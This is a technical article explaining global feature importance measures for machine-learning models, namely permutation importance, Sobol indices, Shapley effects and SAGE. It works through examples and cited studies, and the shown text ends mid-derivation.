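# Global feature importance from permutation, Sobol indices and SAGE, and when it understates a feature's influence

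## What does it mean for a feature to be important to a whole model?

Global feature importance summarises a trained machine-learning model by giving each input a number that measures how much the model depends on that input across a whole dataset. Scientists and engineers compute these scores for models too complicated to read directly, especially neural networks, to check the model for mistakes or to learn about the phenomenon behind the data. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because an input can change a model's output a lot and still score close to zero. Whether such a score is wrong depends on what we mean by importance.

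A model is a function f that takes a list of features X = (X₁, …, X_d), input variables such as a patient's age or one pixel of an image, and returns a prediction f(X) of a target Y. A loss L measures how wrong one prediction is. For quantities, the common choice is squared error, (Y − f(X))². For predicted probabilities, it is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The risk, E[L(Y, f(X))], is the average loss over the data distribution, where E denotes an average. Training searches a family of functions for one whose average loss on the training data is small. After training, f is fixed, so the same record always produces the same prediction.

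*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of daily bike rentals that covers 731 days and has 12 features, such as temperature, wind speed and season. Its model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), accounts for 90% of the variance in rentals on days outside the training data. A local explanation of this model would concern a single prediction, such as why the forecast for one wet Tuesday was low, while a global explanation would concern all the days together. The two can differ and both be correct, because a feature that decides one prediction in a thousand and has no effect on the rest has great local importance for that prediction but hardly any global importance.

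### Taking a feature away from a model that needs it

The natural way to find out how much a model depends on a feature is to remove the feature and see what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces 26 explanation methods, local and global, to this idea and connects it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with one where it is absent.

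A fixed model does not run with an input missing. A neural network, for example, multiplies each input by learned coefficients and adds up the results, so every input has to be a number. Zero cannot simply stand for a missing value, because it may be a black pixel in a photograph and is a newborn's age in an age column. The analyst therefore has to either substitute some value for the feature or build another model without it, and the importance score depends on that choice.

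An invented example shows this dependence. Suppose we want to know how important weight is to a model that predicts lung capacity, where the two features are height H and weight W. All three variables are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. In this imaginary population, lung capacity equals height exactly, but the poorly trained model outputs the person's weight, f = W. Its mean squared error is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

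| How the analyst removes weight | New average squared error | Change from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weight column | 2.0 | +1.6 |
| Average over the marginal distribution | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Average over the conditional distribution | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| Retrain without weight | 0 | −0.4 |

Leo Breiman introduced shuffling for random forests in 2001, and the method is now known as permutation importance. Each person keeps their own height and lung capacity but receives the weight of someone else in the dataset. The weight column still holds the same values, but they are no longer related to the other features or the outcome. The error rises to 2.0 because the predictions vary as much as before but have nothing to do with the person.

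A feature's marginal distribution is its distribution in the whole population, regardless of the other features. To average weight out over this distribution, the analyst runs the model many times for each person, using weights drawn from the whole population, and takes the mean of the predictions. That mean is 0 for everybody, so the error is the variance of lung capacity, 1.0. Shuffling draws replacement weights from the same distribution, but it computes the loss of each scrambled prediction before averaging the losses. Its result is therefore higher by 1.0, the variance of the scrambled predictions.

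The conditional distribution of weight is its distribution among people whose other features are the same, which here means people of the same height. A tall person's weight slot now receives the weights of tall people, and the mean prediction comes to 0.8H. This is very close to the truth, and taking weight away has made the model better: the typical weight for a given height is a cleaner guide to height than a person's own weight is. (An analyst who draws single weights from the conditional distribution, instead of averaging over them, finds no change at all. The error stays at 0.4.)

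Retraining, also called LOCO (leave one covariate out), discards the column and fits a new model to the rest. With only height as input, the new model predicts lung capacity exactly. Of the four procedures, only this one compares two different functions, and the second may have learned to use height in a way the first never did. For this reason, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) set retraining aside in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, saying that it answers "a fundamentally different question" from one about a fixed model.

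All four results are arithmetically correct, yet they disagree even on the sign. Real data produce milder disagreements of this kind. On the bike rental data, Ewald and colleagues found that shuffling and retraining ranked the features differently, and an analyst cannot tell from the rankings alone which one to believe.

### Impossible people

Shuffling and marginal averaging can both give the model unrealistic combinations of feature values, a defect that is hard to see in standardised numbers. Suppose one person in the data is 190 cm tall and weighs 90 kg, and another is 150 cm tall and weighs 45 kg. If the shuffle swaps their weights, the model receives a person of 190 cm and 45 kg, whose body-mass index of about 12 is close to the limit of survival. The data contain nobody like that, so the model never had to predict for such a person.

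*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) plots hip size against waist size for real people, whose measurements form a narrow band. Shuffling one of the two columns puts many points well outside that band, in combinations unlike any probable human body. Shuffling other features creates impossible records, such as patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic, or people who finished school before they were born. Mase and colleagues conclude that users cannot trust an explanation built on such records, because the model is extrapolating and its predictions are at best unreliable and possibly meaningless.

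Conditional averaging avoids most of this, but the analyst must first estimate how each feature behaves given all the others, which is hard with many features. The marginal distribution is already available in the data. Conditional averaging can also give credit to a feature that the model does not contain. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body-mass index out of the model, then computed importance scores for all five features. Body-mass index scored zero under marginal removal but received some of the credit under conditional removal, because it is correlated with features in the model.

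Chen and colleagues say that whether this is a fault depends on the application. They describe two tests, one favouring marginal scores and the other conditional scores. In the first, loan applicants want to know what to change so that a bank's model will rate them a better risk. Changing features in the order of their marginal scores lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional scores. In the second, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40.

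The loan test's result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the mean, and the test moved features to their means. The gene result also depends partly on the kind of model, a sparse regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The distinction still seems right, because the bank's applicants have to deal with this particular model, including its quirks, while a biologist would willingly switch to another model that predicts as well.

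### Three questions under one word

Before choosing a removal method, the analyst has to decide what they want to know. Mase and colleagues distinguish three meanings of calling a variable important: changing it has a causal effect on the outcome, losing it makes predictions less accurate, or changing it changes the prediction. Experiments on f can't answer the causal question, which needs evidence about the world. The other two questions are about the model, and they are often confused with another question about the data.

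A feature can be important in the sense that the model's output responds strongly to it. Sobol indices measure this kind of importance by dividing up the variance of the output. They don't use the target Y, so they don't depend on whether the output is correct.

Importance can instead mean how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature, and in that sense Y is indispensable. Permutation importance measures this, as does SAGE, which divides a model's reduction in loss among its features. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of removal methods. Some scores compare the prediction made with features removed to the true label, while others compare it to the model's own full prediction. The two kinds of score can disagree completely, since a feature may raise and lower predictions without making them any better on average.

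Or one can ask how much information the feature carries about the target, whatever the model at hand does with it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, the paper that introduced SAGE, give this an exact form. For a set S of features, the universal predictive power is

v(S) = (lowest risk of any constant prediction) − (lowest risk of any function of the features in S).

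The formula does not include the given model f. If f is the best possible predictor, which trained networks usually are not, questions about its accuracy and questions about information can have the same answer. This is probably why people confuse the two.

A feature can carry information about Y on its own, and it can add information to what the other features provide. Ewald and colleagues give an example of each way these can differ. In the first, Y is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips lands heads. Either flip alone gives no information about Y, but the two together determine it. In the second, Y equals X₁, and X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of X₁. X₂ predicts Y very well on its own but adds nothing once X₁ is known. A doctor who wants to know which blood markers go with a disease is interested in the information each carries alone. If she wants to know whether she can skip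 one of the tests, she needs to know what it adds to the others.

The lung-capacity model separates the three questions:

| | Weight | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Response: share of the output's variance due to the feature | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy: rise in squared error after shuffling | 1.6 | 0 |
| Information alone: share of the target's variance it can explain | 64% | 100% |
| Information added to the other feature | 0% | 36% |

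The model predicts lung capacity from weight alone, so its modest accuracy depends entirely on weight. But weight adds no information about lung capacity once height is known. The model ignores height, which would be enough on its own to predict lung capacity.

A score of zero for height is correct about the model but badly wrong about lungs, so whether it is an underestimate depends on which of the two it is meant to describe. No experiment can settle that choice. Mase and colleagues point out that we can't rank attribution methods by how well they recover known true attributions, as we rank prediction methods against known outcomes, because the methods define different quantities.

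Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, call importance "inherently subjective" and illustrate this with house prices. The number of rooms and the floor area overlap heavily, so someone who wants the unique contribution of each should lower both scores for the overlap, while someone who wants useful predictors should not. They still propose a minimal rule that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when it adds nothing about the target to the remaining features. This rule concerns the data and the best predictor rather than a particular trained model, and it is sensible for selecting variables in a scientific study. In the lung-capacity example, it gives weight an importance of zero, which a physiologist would accept. An auditor who had to explain the predictions of f = W could fairly call that score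 an underestimate, because weight is the only feature in the formula.

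## How do permutation importance and Sobol indices work?

Permutation importance and Sobol indices both measure feature importance without retraining the model. Each replaces one feature's values and measures the resulting change, in the model's error for permutation importance and in its output for Sobol indices. Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a system's inputs affects its output. If the features are independent and the model is as accurate as the data allow, permutation importance under squared error ranks features in the same order as one of the Sobol indices.

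### Shuffling one column

To score a feature Xⱼ, the analyst takes the trained model and a dataset of N records, preferably ones the model did not train on, and follows these steps:

1. Run the model on the records and compute the average loss. This is the baseline.
2. Shuffle column j among the records, and leave the other columns and the outcomes where they are.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled records and compute the average loss again.
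4. Subtract the baseline from the new loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with K different shuffles and average the K differences.

The analyst then restores the column and moves on to the next feature. Step 5 repeats the shuffle because a single shuffle can, by chance, give many records a value close to their own. With N records, d features and K shuffles per feature, the procedure takes N(1 + Kd) model runs, so 1,000 records, 10 features and 5 shuffles per feature need 51,000 runs.

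Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write down the quantity that this procedure estimates. For squared error it is

PIⱼ = E[(Y − f(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²],

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except Xⱼ, and X′ⱼ is a fresh value from the marginal distribution of Xⱼ, unrelated to the record's other features and its outcome. For a different loss, replace the squares.

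In *Random Forests*, Breiman applied the procedure without setting aside any test data. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random resample of the data, which leaves out a bit more than a third of the records. Breiman used these left-out records, called out-of-bag, as the test set. He shuffled one variable's values among each tree's out-of-bag records, ran the records down that tree, combined the votes of all the trees, and reported the percentage increase in misclassified records. One of his datasets held the yes-or-no votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues, which the forest used to classify each member as a Republican or a Democrat. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

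In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 8 had the second-highest importance score, but adding it to a forest that already used variable 2 lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two variables carry some of the same information. Breiman called the approach "only a beginning".

Software packages have since implemented it in different ways. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests* (MDA, mean decrease accuracy, is another name for permutation importance), read the code of the most popular packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three distinct definitions. The Python library scikit-learn scores the whole forest on a separate test set. The R package ranger follows Breiman and scores each tree on its own out-of-bag records. The package randomForestSRC offers a version that shuffles separately for every tree and averages the trees'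 predictions before it computes the loss. With independent features and a large forest, this last version gives half the score of the others. The cause is the one that separated shuffling from marginal averaging in the lung-capacity example: averaging first removes the variance of the scrambled predictions. (Another R package, randomForest, also divides the score by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues object that a useless feature has a standard deviation near zero, so the division can make its score large.)

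### Splitting up the variance of the output

The Soviet mathematician Ilya Sobol published his decomposition in 1990. It assumes that the features are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the rest. They may otherwise have any distribution, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) points out. Sobol writes the model as a sum of pieces, one for every set of features:

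f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(X₁, …, X_d)

Here f₀ is the average output. The main effect fᵢ(Xᵢ) = E[f | Xᵢ] − f₀ is how far the average output shifts when Xᵢ takes a given value and all the other features vary freely. The interaction fᵢⱼ = E[f | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀ is the joint effect of Xᵢ and Xⱼ beyond their main effects. Interactions among larger sets are defined the same way. Every piece averages to zero over each of its own features, which makes the pieces uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

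The first-order Sobol index is the main effect's share of that variance:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f).

The total Sobol index adds up the shares of all the pieces that contain Xᵢ, alone or in company. It has a shorter formula:

STᵢ = E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(f).

The total index measures how much the output still varies when every feature except Xᵢ is fixed, averaged over the settings of the other features. It is never smaller than the first-order index, and the gap between them is the share of variance that Xᵢ produces only through interactions. Homma and Saltelli proposed the total index in 1996 because the first-order index leaves interactions out, according to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024). With 20 features, the variance splits into more than a million pieces, so most analysts report only these two indices for each feature.

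### A first-order index of zero

The model f = X₁ + X₂·X₃ has three independent features, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The average output is 0. If we know only X₁, the average output is X₁, because the product averages to 0. This main effect has variance 1. If we know only X₂, the average output is X₂ times the average of X₃, which is 0 whatever X₂ is. So X₂ has no main effect, and by symmetry neither does X₃. The only other nonzero piece is the interaction X₂·X₃, whose variance is E[X₂²]·E[X₃²] = 1. The variance of the output is therefore 1 + 1 = 2.

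| Feature | Main effect | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In a record where X₃ is 2, raising X₂ by one unit raises the output by 2. In a record where X₃ is −2, the same change lowers the output by 2. These effects cancel on average, so the first-order index of X₂ is zero, and an analyst who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly conclude that the model ignores X₂. X₂ also affects the variance of the output, which is 1 when X₂ is fixed at 0 and 10 when X₂ is fixed at 3. The first-order index does not measure this change in variance because it uses only the average output at each value of X₂.

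In the coin-flip example from the previous section, each flip has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1 when the model predicts the outcome perfectly.

A zero in the total index is much stronger evidence. With independent features it occurs only if the model does not depend on the feature, as Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, note, citing earlier work. (Strictly, the model could still depend on it at inputs that have no chance of occurring.)

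Both indices depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the model. Suppose only the mean of X₃ changes, from 0 to 1, while its variance and the formula for f stay the same. The variance of the output rises to 3. X₂ now has a main effect, because its average multiplier is no longer zero. Its first-order index rises from 0 to 1/3, and its total index rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Anyone who reports that a feature has a first-order index near zero should therefore state which population was used, especially if people will use the model on a different one.

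In the original example, the total indices add up to 1.5 because the interaction between X₂ and X₃ counts in full for both. To get scores that add up to 1, that shared half of the variance has to be split between the two features, as Shapley effects do.

### Two tables of random inputs

These averages can't be worked out by hand for a neural network, so the analyst estimates them by sampling. The usual procedure starts with two tables, A and B, each with N rows of independently drawn inputs and one column per feature. For each feature i, the analyst copies A and replaces column i with column i of B to make another table, C⁽ⁱ⁾. The analyst then runs the model on every row of every table.

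Here is one row for feature 2 of the model X₁ + X₂·X₃:

| Table | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| C⁽²⁾ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Rows A and C⁽²⁾ agree on everything except X₂, so any difference between their outputs is the work of X₂, including its interactions. Half the squared difference, here (−1 − 2)²/2 = 4.5, averages over many rows to E[Var(f | X₋₂)], the top of the total index. Rows B and C⁽²⁾ agree only on X₂. Half their squared difference, here 12.5, averages to the variance that knowledge of X₂ alone does not explain. In an estimator that Jansen published in 1999, with V for the variance of the outputs in table A, this becomes

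STᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ (f(A) − f(C⁽ⁱ⁾))² / V,

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − (1/2N) Σ (f(B) − f(C⁽ⁱ⁾))² / V,

with the sums running over the N rows. In the example the half squared differences settle at 1 and 2, which gives ST₂ = 1/2 and S₂ = 1 − 2/2 = 0. One row is obviously far too few: 4.5 and 12.5 are nowhere near 1 and 2.

With d features, tables A and B take N model runs each and every feature takes N more, for a total of N(d + 2). The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of features, which requires much less computation than estimating 2^d separate pieces, but N itself often has to be large. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed Sobol indices for a network with a single layer of 10 hidden units that predicts diabetes from 8 clinical measurements. The estimates converged as they raised the sample size N from 128 to 65,536,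 which by the formula takes 655,360 model runs at the largest size. They drew quasi-random points, which cover the input space with fewer gaps and clusters than random points do.

Glucose, body-mass index and age ranked highest. As a check, Miao and Matveev retrained the network on those three and insulin, and it reached about 80% accuracy on the test patients, against 82.5% with all eight measurements. With only 200 test patients, that gap amounts to five people. The other four measurements gave 69%. The result roughly supports the ranking, though the decomposition treats body-mass index and skin thickness as independent, which they surely are not.

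Miao and Matveev call the method "practically impossible to apply" to the larger convolutional networks used on images. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, so each sample row would need 3,074 runs.

### Why one score is twice the other

Table C⁽ⁱ⁾ resembles a dataset with a shuffled column because, in both, one feature's values are unrelated to the rest of the row. For squared error, we can work out exactly how the two scores relate.

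Write f for the model's prediction on a record, f′ for its prediction after the shuffle, and R = Y − f for its original error. The new error is Y − f′ = R + (f − f′), and its square is

R² + 2R(f − f′) + (f − f′)².

Averaging this and subtracting the baseline E[R²] leaves

PIⱼ = E[(f − f′)²] + 2E[R(f − f′)].

So far this needs no assumption about the model. Now suppose that f is the conditional mean of Y, the best possible predictor under squared error. Its errors then average to zero at every value of X, and the replacement value has no connection with Y, so the second term vanishes. Suppose also that the features are independent, and hold X₋ⱼ fixed. Then f and f′ are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. This gives

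PIⱼ = 2E[Var(f | X₋ⱼ)] = 2 Var(f) · STⱼ.

For X₁ + X₂·X₃, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 for every feature. Calculating the increase in squared error directly gives the same result. Shuffling X₁ adds E[(X₁ − X′₁)²] = 2, and shuffling X₂ adds E[(X₂ − X′₂)²]·E[X₃²] = 2 × 1 = 2. Permutation importance, like the total index, detects a feature that acts only through an interaction. But it has no counterpart to the first-order index, so it doesn't distinguish X₁, which acts alone, from X₂, which has no effect without X₃.

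The lung-capacity model in the previous section is not the conditional mean. With f = W and Y = H, the first term, E[(W − W′)²], is 2, and the second is 2E[(H − W)(W − W′)] = 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4. Their sum is 1.6, as in that section's table. The second term is negative because the model's errors were related to weight, so shuffling weight removed some of that error, though it added more than it removed.

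The second term disappears for any model if the analyst replaces Y with the model's own predictions. R is then zero for every record, and ordinary permutation code returns E[(f − f′)²], which for independent features equals 2 Var(f) · STⱼ. The same code therefore measures the accuracy that depends on a feature when the target is Y, and the output variance that involves the feature when the target is the model's predictions. Few users of permutation importance seem to choose the target deliberately.

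More than a decade passed before anyone connected the two scores. In 2013, Gregorutti and colleagues proved that in an additive model, one without interactions, permutation importance equals 2 Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ)), where fⱼ is the part of the model that contains Xⱼ. Bénard and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Gregorutti with the first link to the total Sobol index. They attribute the delay to the assumption that features are independent, which suits engineers who choose their own simulation inputs but seldom fits real-world data. Bénard and colleagues then proved that for random forests on independent features, permutation importance converges to twice the unnormalised total index as the sample size grows, under technical conditions on how the trees grow. Borgonovo and colleagues state the same identity for any model that predicts perfectly, though their paper mainly argues that unrestricted shuffling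 is unsafe when features are correlated.

Published indices don't all use the same denominator. Bénard and colleagues divide by the variance of Y, including noise, while most authors divide by the variance of f. If Y in our example had extra noise of variance 2, their total index for each feature would be 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the permutation importance would still be 2.

When f is the conditional mean, E[Var(f | X₋ⱼ)] is also the explained variance lost by replacing f with the best predictor from the other features. So for an ideal model with independent features, ranking features by response, accuracy or added information, which the previous section distinguished, gives the same order. Trained networks on real data meet these two conditions only approximately, if at all. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a generalised total Sobol index that extends this to losses other than squared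 error, and note that it satisfies their minimal rule for when importance should be zero.

Even when the assumptions behind the scores hold, their scale can mislead. In a linear model, the formula of Gregorutti and colleagues gives feature j a permutation importance of 2αⱼ²Var(Xⱼ), where αⱼ is its coefficient. If one feature's coefficient is a tenth of another's and the two vary equally, its score is a hundredth of the other's. Its bar on a chart would be barely visible, though the feature moves the output a tenth as far as the other does. Taking the square root of each score returns them to the scale of the output.

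### Masks and concepts

Sobol indices assume independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly related, and drawing every pixel independently produces static. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, still applied Sobol indices to individual pixels, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits of 784 pixels. They judged the total Sobol index and a method based on finite differences the best of those they tried. However, the digits are small and centred, which helps a score that belongs to a fixed pixel position.

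In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divide a photograph into an 11 × 11 grid and use 121 random mask values, one per cell, as the inputs. A value of 1 leaves the cell unchanged, 0 replaces it with a baseline such as black, and values in between partly darken it. The mask values are independent because the analyst draws them that way. The output is the network's score for one class, such as "lynx". With N = 32, the formula gives 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the network, about half as many as RISE, a rival method that also uses random masks.

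A cell's total index is now the share of the variation in the lynx score, under random darkening of this photograph, that involves that cell. It is a local explanation, despite its origin in global sensitivity analysis, because it uses only this photograph. It doesn't use the correct label. The index also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether covering a cell raises or lowers the score, but Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from blacking out each cell separately. The gap between the total and first-order indices still measures the cell's interactions with other cells. In one of their pictures, the tips of the lynx's ears matter in combination with an eye but not by themselves, so they have a high total index and a low first-order one.

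Fel and colleagues tested the method by erasing pixels in order of importance and tracking how fast the class score fell. On 2,000 photographs and a standard network, the average score on this test was 0.121 for Sobol indices, 0.127 for RISE and 0.235 for random erasure (lower is better). The test probably favours mask-based methods somewhat, because it blanks out pixels much as the masks do.

For text, a mask value above 0.5 keeps a word and any other value deletes it, so the average mask removes half the sentence. With these masks, the method did worse than deleting one word at a time. On film reviews and the language model BERT, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.662 for Sobol indices (0.598 with signs) and 0.531 for single deletions. Fel and colleagues then changed only the distribution of the masks, lowering the threshold to 0.05 so that far fewer words were removed, and the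 score improved to 0.527. As with X₂ and the mean of X₃, a word's index depends on the values of the other inputs, and these are not typical when half the sentence is missing.

Averaging such maps over a thousand photographs doesn't give a very useful global score, since the top-left cell holds an ear in one picture and sky in the next. Learned concepts avoid this problem. A concept is a direction in a network's internal activations that responds to some recurring pattern, such as fur or a wheel. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes concept extraction as dictionary learning, which approximates each internal activation by a weighted sum of a limited set of directions. To compute Sobol indices for concepts, the analyst multiplies each concept's weight by an independent random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and runs the remaining layers of the network. A concept's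 index is the share of the output's variance that comes from varying its weight. Because the same concept can occur in many images, it makes sense to average its index over a dataset.

That average is global, but it measures importance only within a particular dictionary of concepts. Anything the dictionary fails to capture has no score, and a low score for a concept is no evidence about the importance of any single pixel, which may feed into many concepts at once. Fel moved to concepts partly because, in trials with real users, attribution maps helped people spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complicated ones.

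Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, uses Sobol indices to choose which concepts to remove from a language model. Her method, TaCo, looks for the concepts that contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute such as gender, and removes them from the model's internal representation of a text. A concept whose influence is underestimated can therefore stay in the representation. The total index is safer for this purpose because a concept that reveals gender only in combination with another one would, like X₂, have a first-order index of zero.

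## How do Shapley effects and SAGE divide the credit?

Shapley effects and SAGE values both use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members, so they don't double-count interactions as total Sobol indices do. Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output among the features, while SAGE values divide the model's reduction in loss.

### The Shapley value

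Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. It starts from a value function v, where v(S) is the amount a set S of team members would earn without the others. An empty team earns nothing. If the members join one at a time, each receives the increase in earnings when they join. That increase depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible joining orders.

When the members are the d features of a model, the Shapley value of feature i is

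φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weights come from the random order. Feature i is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number of features ahead of it up to d−1, and all groups of the same size are equally likely to be the ones ahead.

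Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of the full set of features.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

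Simpler rules lack at least one of these properties. An equal split among all features has every property except the dummy property, because it gives credit to features that contribute nothing. Always adding features in the same order violates only symmetry, because if two features carry the same information, the earlier one gets all the credit for it.

Statisticians used the same averaging for linear regression long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* traces it to a 1980 book by Lindeman and colleagues, who added the variables to a regression in every possible order and averaged the improvement each one made in R², the share of variance explained.

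The four properties determine how to divide v, but they leave the choice of v open. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, list value functions for single predictions, whole datasets and scales in between, and complain that this flexibility has fragmented the definitions. Two analysts can therefore both report "the Shapley value" of a feature when they have measured different things.

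### Dividing the variance

In 2014 Art Owen proposed the value function v(S) = Var(E[f | X_S]), the part of the output's variance that the features in S explain. Song, Nelson and Staum studied it for dependent inputs in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016) and named the resulting Shapley values Shapley effects. Dividing the effects by Var(f) gives shares that add up to 1.

For f = X₁ + X₂·X₃ with independent standard normal features, X₁ alone explains a variance of 1. X₂ alone explains nothing, and neither does X₃, but together they explain 1. The three features have six possible orders:

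| Order | Added by X₁ | Added by X₂ | Added by X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Divided by the total variance of 2, the Shapley effects are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The interaction contributes its variance only once both X₂ and X₃ are known, so all of it is credited to whichever comes later in an ordering of the features. Each comes later in half the orderings, so each gets half of that variance.

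The same reasoning applies to larger interactions. The variance from an interaction among k features is credited to whichever of them is added last, and each is last in 1/k of the orderings. With independent features, a Shapley effect is therefore the feature's main-effect variance, plus half the variance from each two-way interaction that involves it, a third from each three-way interaction, and so on, all divided by Var(f). Borgonovo and colleagues give a version for any value function, which takes the value of each set beyond what its smaller subsets already account for and divides it equally among the set's members.

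Both Sobol indices appear in this average. When feature i comes first, it adds Var(E[f | Xᵢ]), the numerator of its first-order index. When it comes last, it adds the variance the other features leave unexplained, E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)], which is the numerator of its total index. For independent features, the Shapley effect lies between the two indices. In a product of ten independent standard normal features, for example, each feature has a first-order index of 0, a total index of 1 and a Shapley effect of 0.1. Setting any one of them to zero would make the output zero for every record, yet each gets only a tenth of the credit because the Shapley effect divides their single interaction equally among all ten.

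Sobol's decomposition requires independent features, but the variance that a set of features explains is well defined even when they are dependent. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* compares Shapley effects with an earlier extension of the decomposition to dependent features. That extension isn't available for correlated normal variables, and it can give a feature negative importance, ranking it below features that the function ignores. Shapley effects are never negative, because learning one more feature cannot reduce the explained variance.

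However, they can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. If f = X₁, and X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, then X₂ alone explains ρ² of the variance but adds nothing after X₁, so its Shapley effect is ρ²/2. In the lung-capacity example, where the model outputs weight and the correlation between height and weight is 0.8, height gets 0.32 and weight gets 0.68.

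Shapley effects also depend on the population. Borgonovo and colleagues computed them for the medical insurance premiums of 986 people, described by ten features such as age, weight and past transplants. Age had the largest effect in the whole dataset, but among people between 30 and 40, past transplants did. Part of this change is expected, because age varies little within a ten-year band and so can explain little of the variation in premiums. Still, an insurer who saw only the overall ranking could easily miss how much past transplants affect premiums for customers in their thirties.

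### Dividing the reduction in loss

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, uses the target Y. Let f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] be the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known. The value function of Covert and colleagues is

v_f(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))],

where f_∅ is the average prediction over the whole population. It measures how much the loss falls when the model moves from that single average to a prediction based on S. The SAGE value of feature i is its Shapley value for v_f:

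SAGEᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v_f(S ∪ {i}) − v_f(S)] / C(d−1, |S|).

SAGE uses only averages of the given model's predictions, while universal predictive power, from the first section, allows the best possible predictor for each set S.

The SAGE values add up to the difference between the risk of the average prediction and the risk of the full model. Unlike Shapley effects, they can be negative, because a feature can make a flawed model's predictions worse. Covert and colleagues propose using SAGE values to find corrupted data. They took a model trained on a Portuguese bank's marketing records and tested it on data where they had shifted the month by one or changed the unit of call duration from minutes to seconds or hours. The altered feature's SAGE value visibly differed from its value on clean data, which pointed to the corrupted column.

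Applying an invertible transformation to a feature does not change its SAGE value, provided the model undoes the transformation before it predicts. A gene therefore has the same score whether the data record its count or the logarithm of its count. Scores based on slopes can change, because a slope depends on the feature's scale.

For squared error, SAGE is closely related to Shapley effects. As in the derivation for permutation importance, write R = Y − f for the model's original error. When only S is known, the error is

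Y − f_S = R + (f − f_S).

Squaring this, averaging it, and subtracting the result from the same expression for the empty set leaves

v_f(S) = Var(E[f | X_S]) + 2 Cov(R, f_S).

The variance term is exactly the value function of Shapley effects. If f is the conditional mean of Y, its errors average to zero at every value of X, so the covariance is zero for every S. The two value functions are then identical, and

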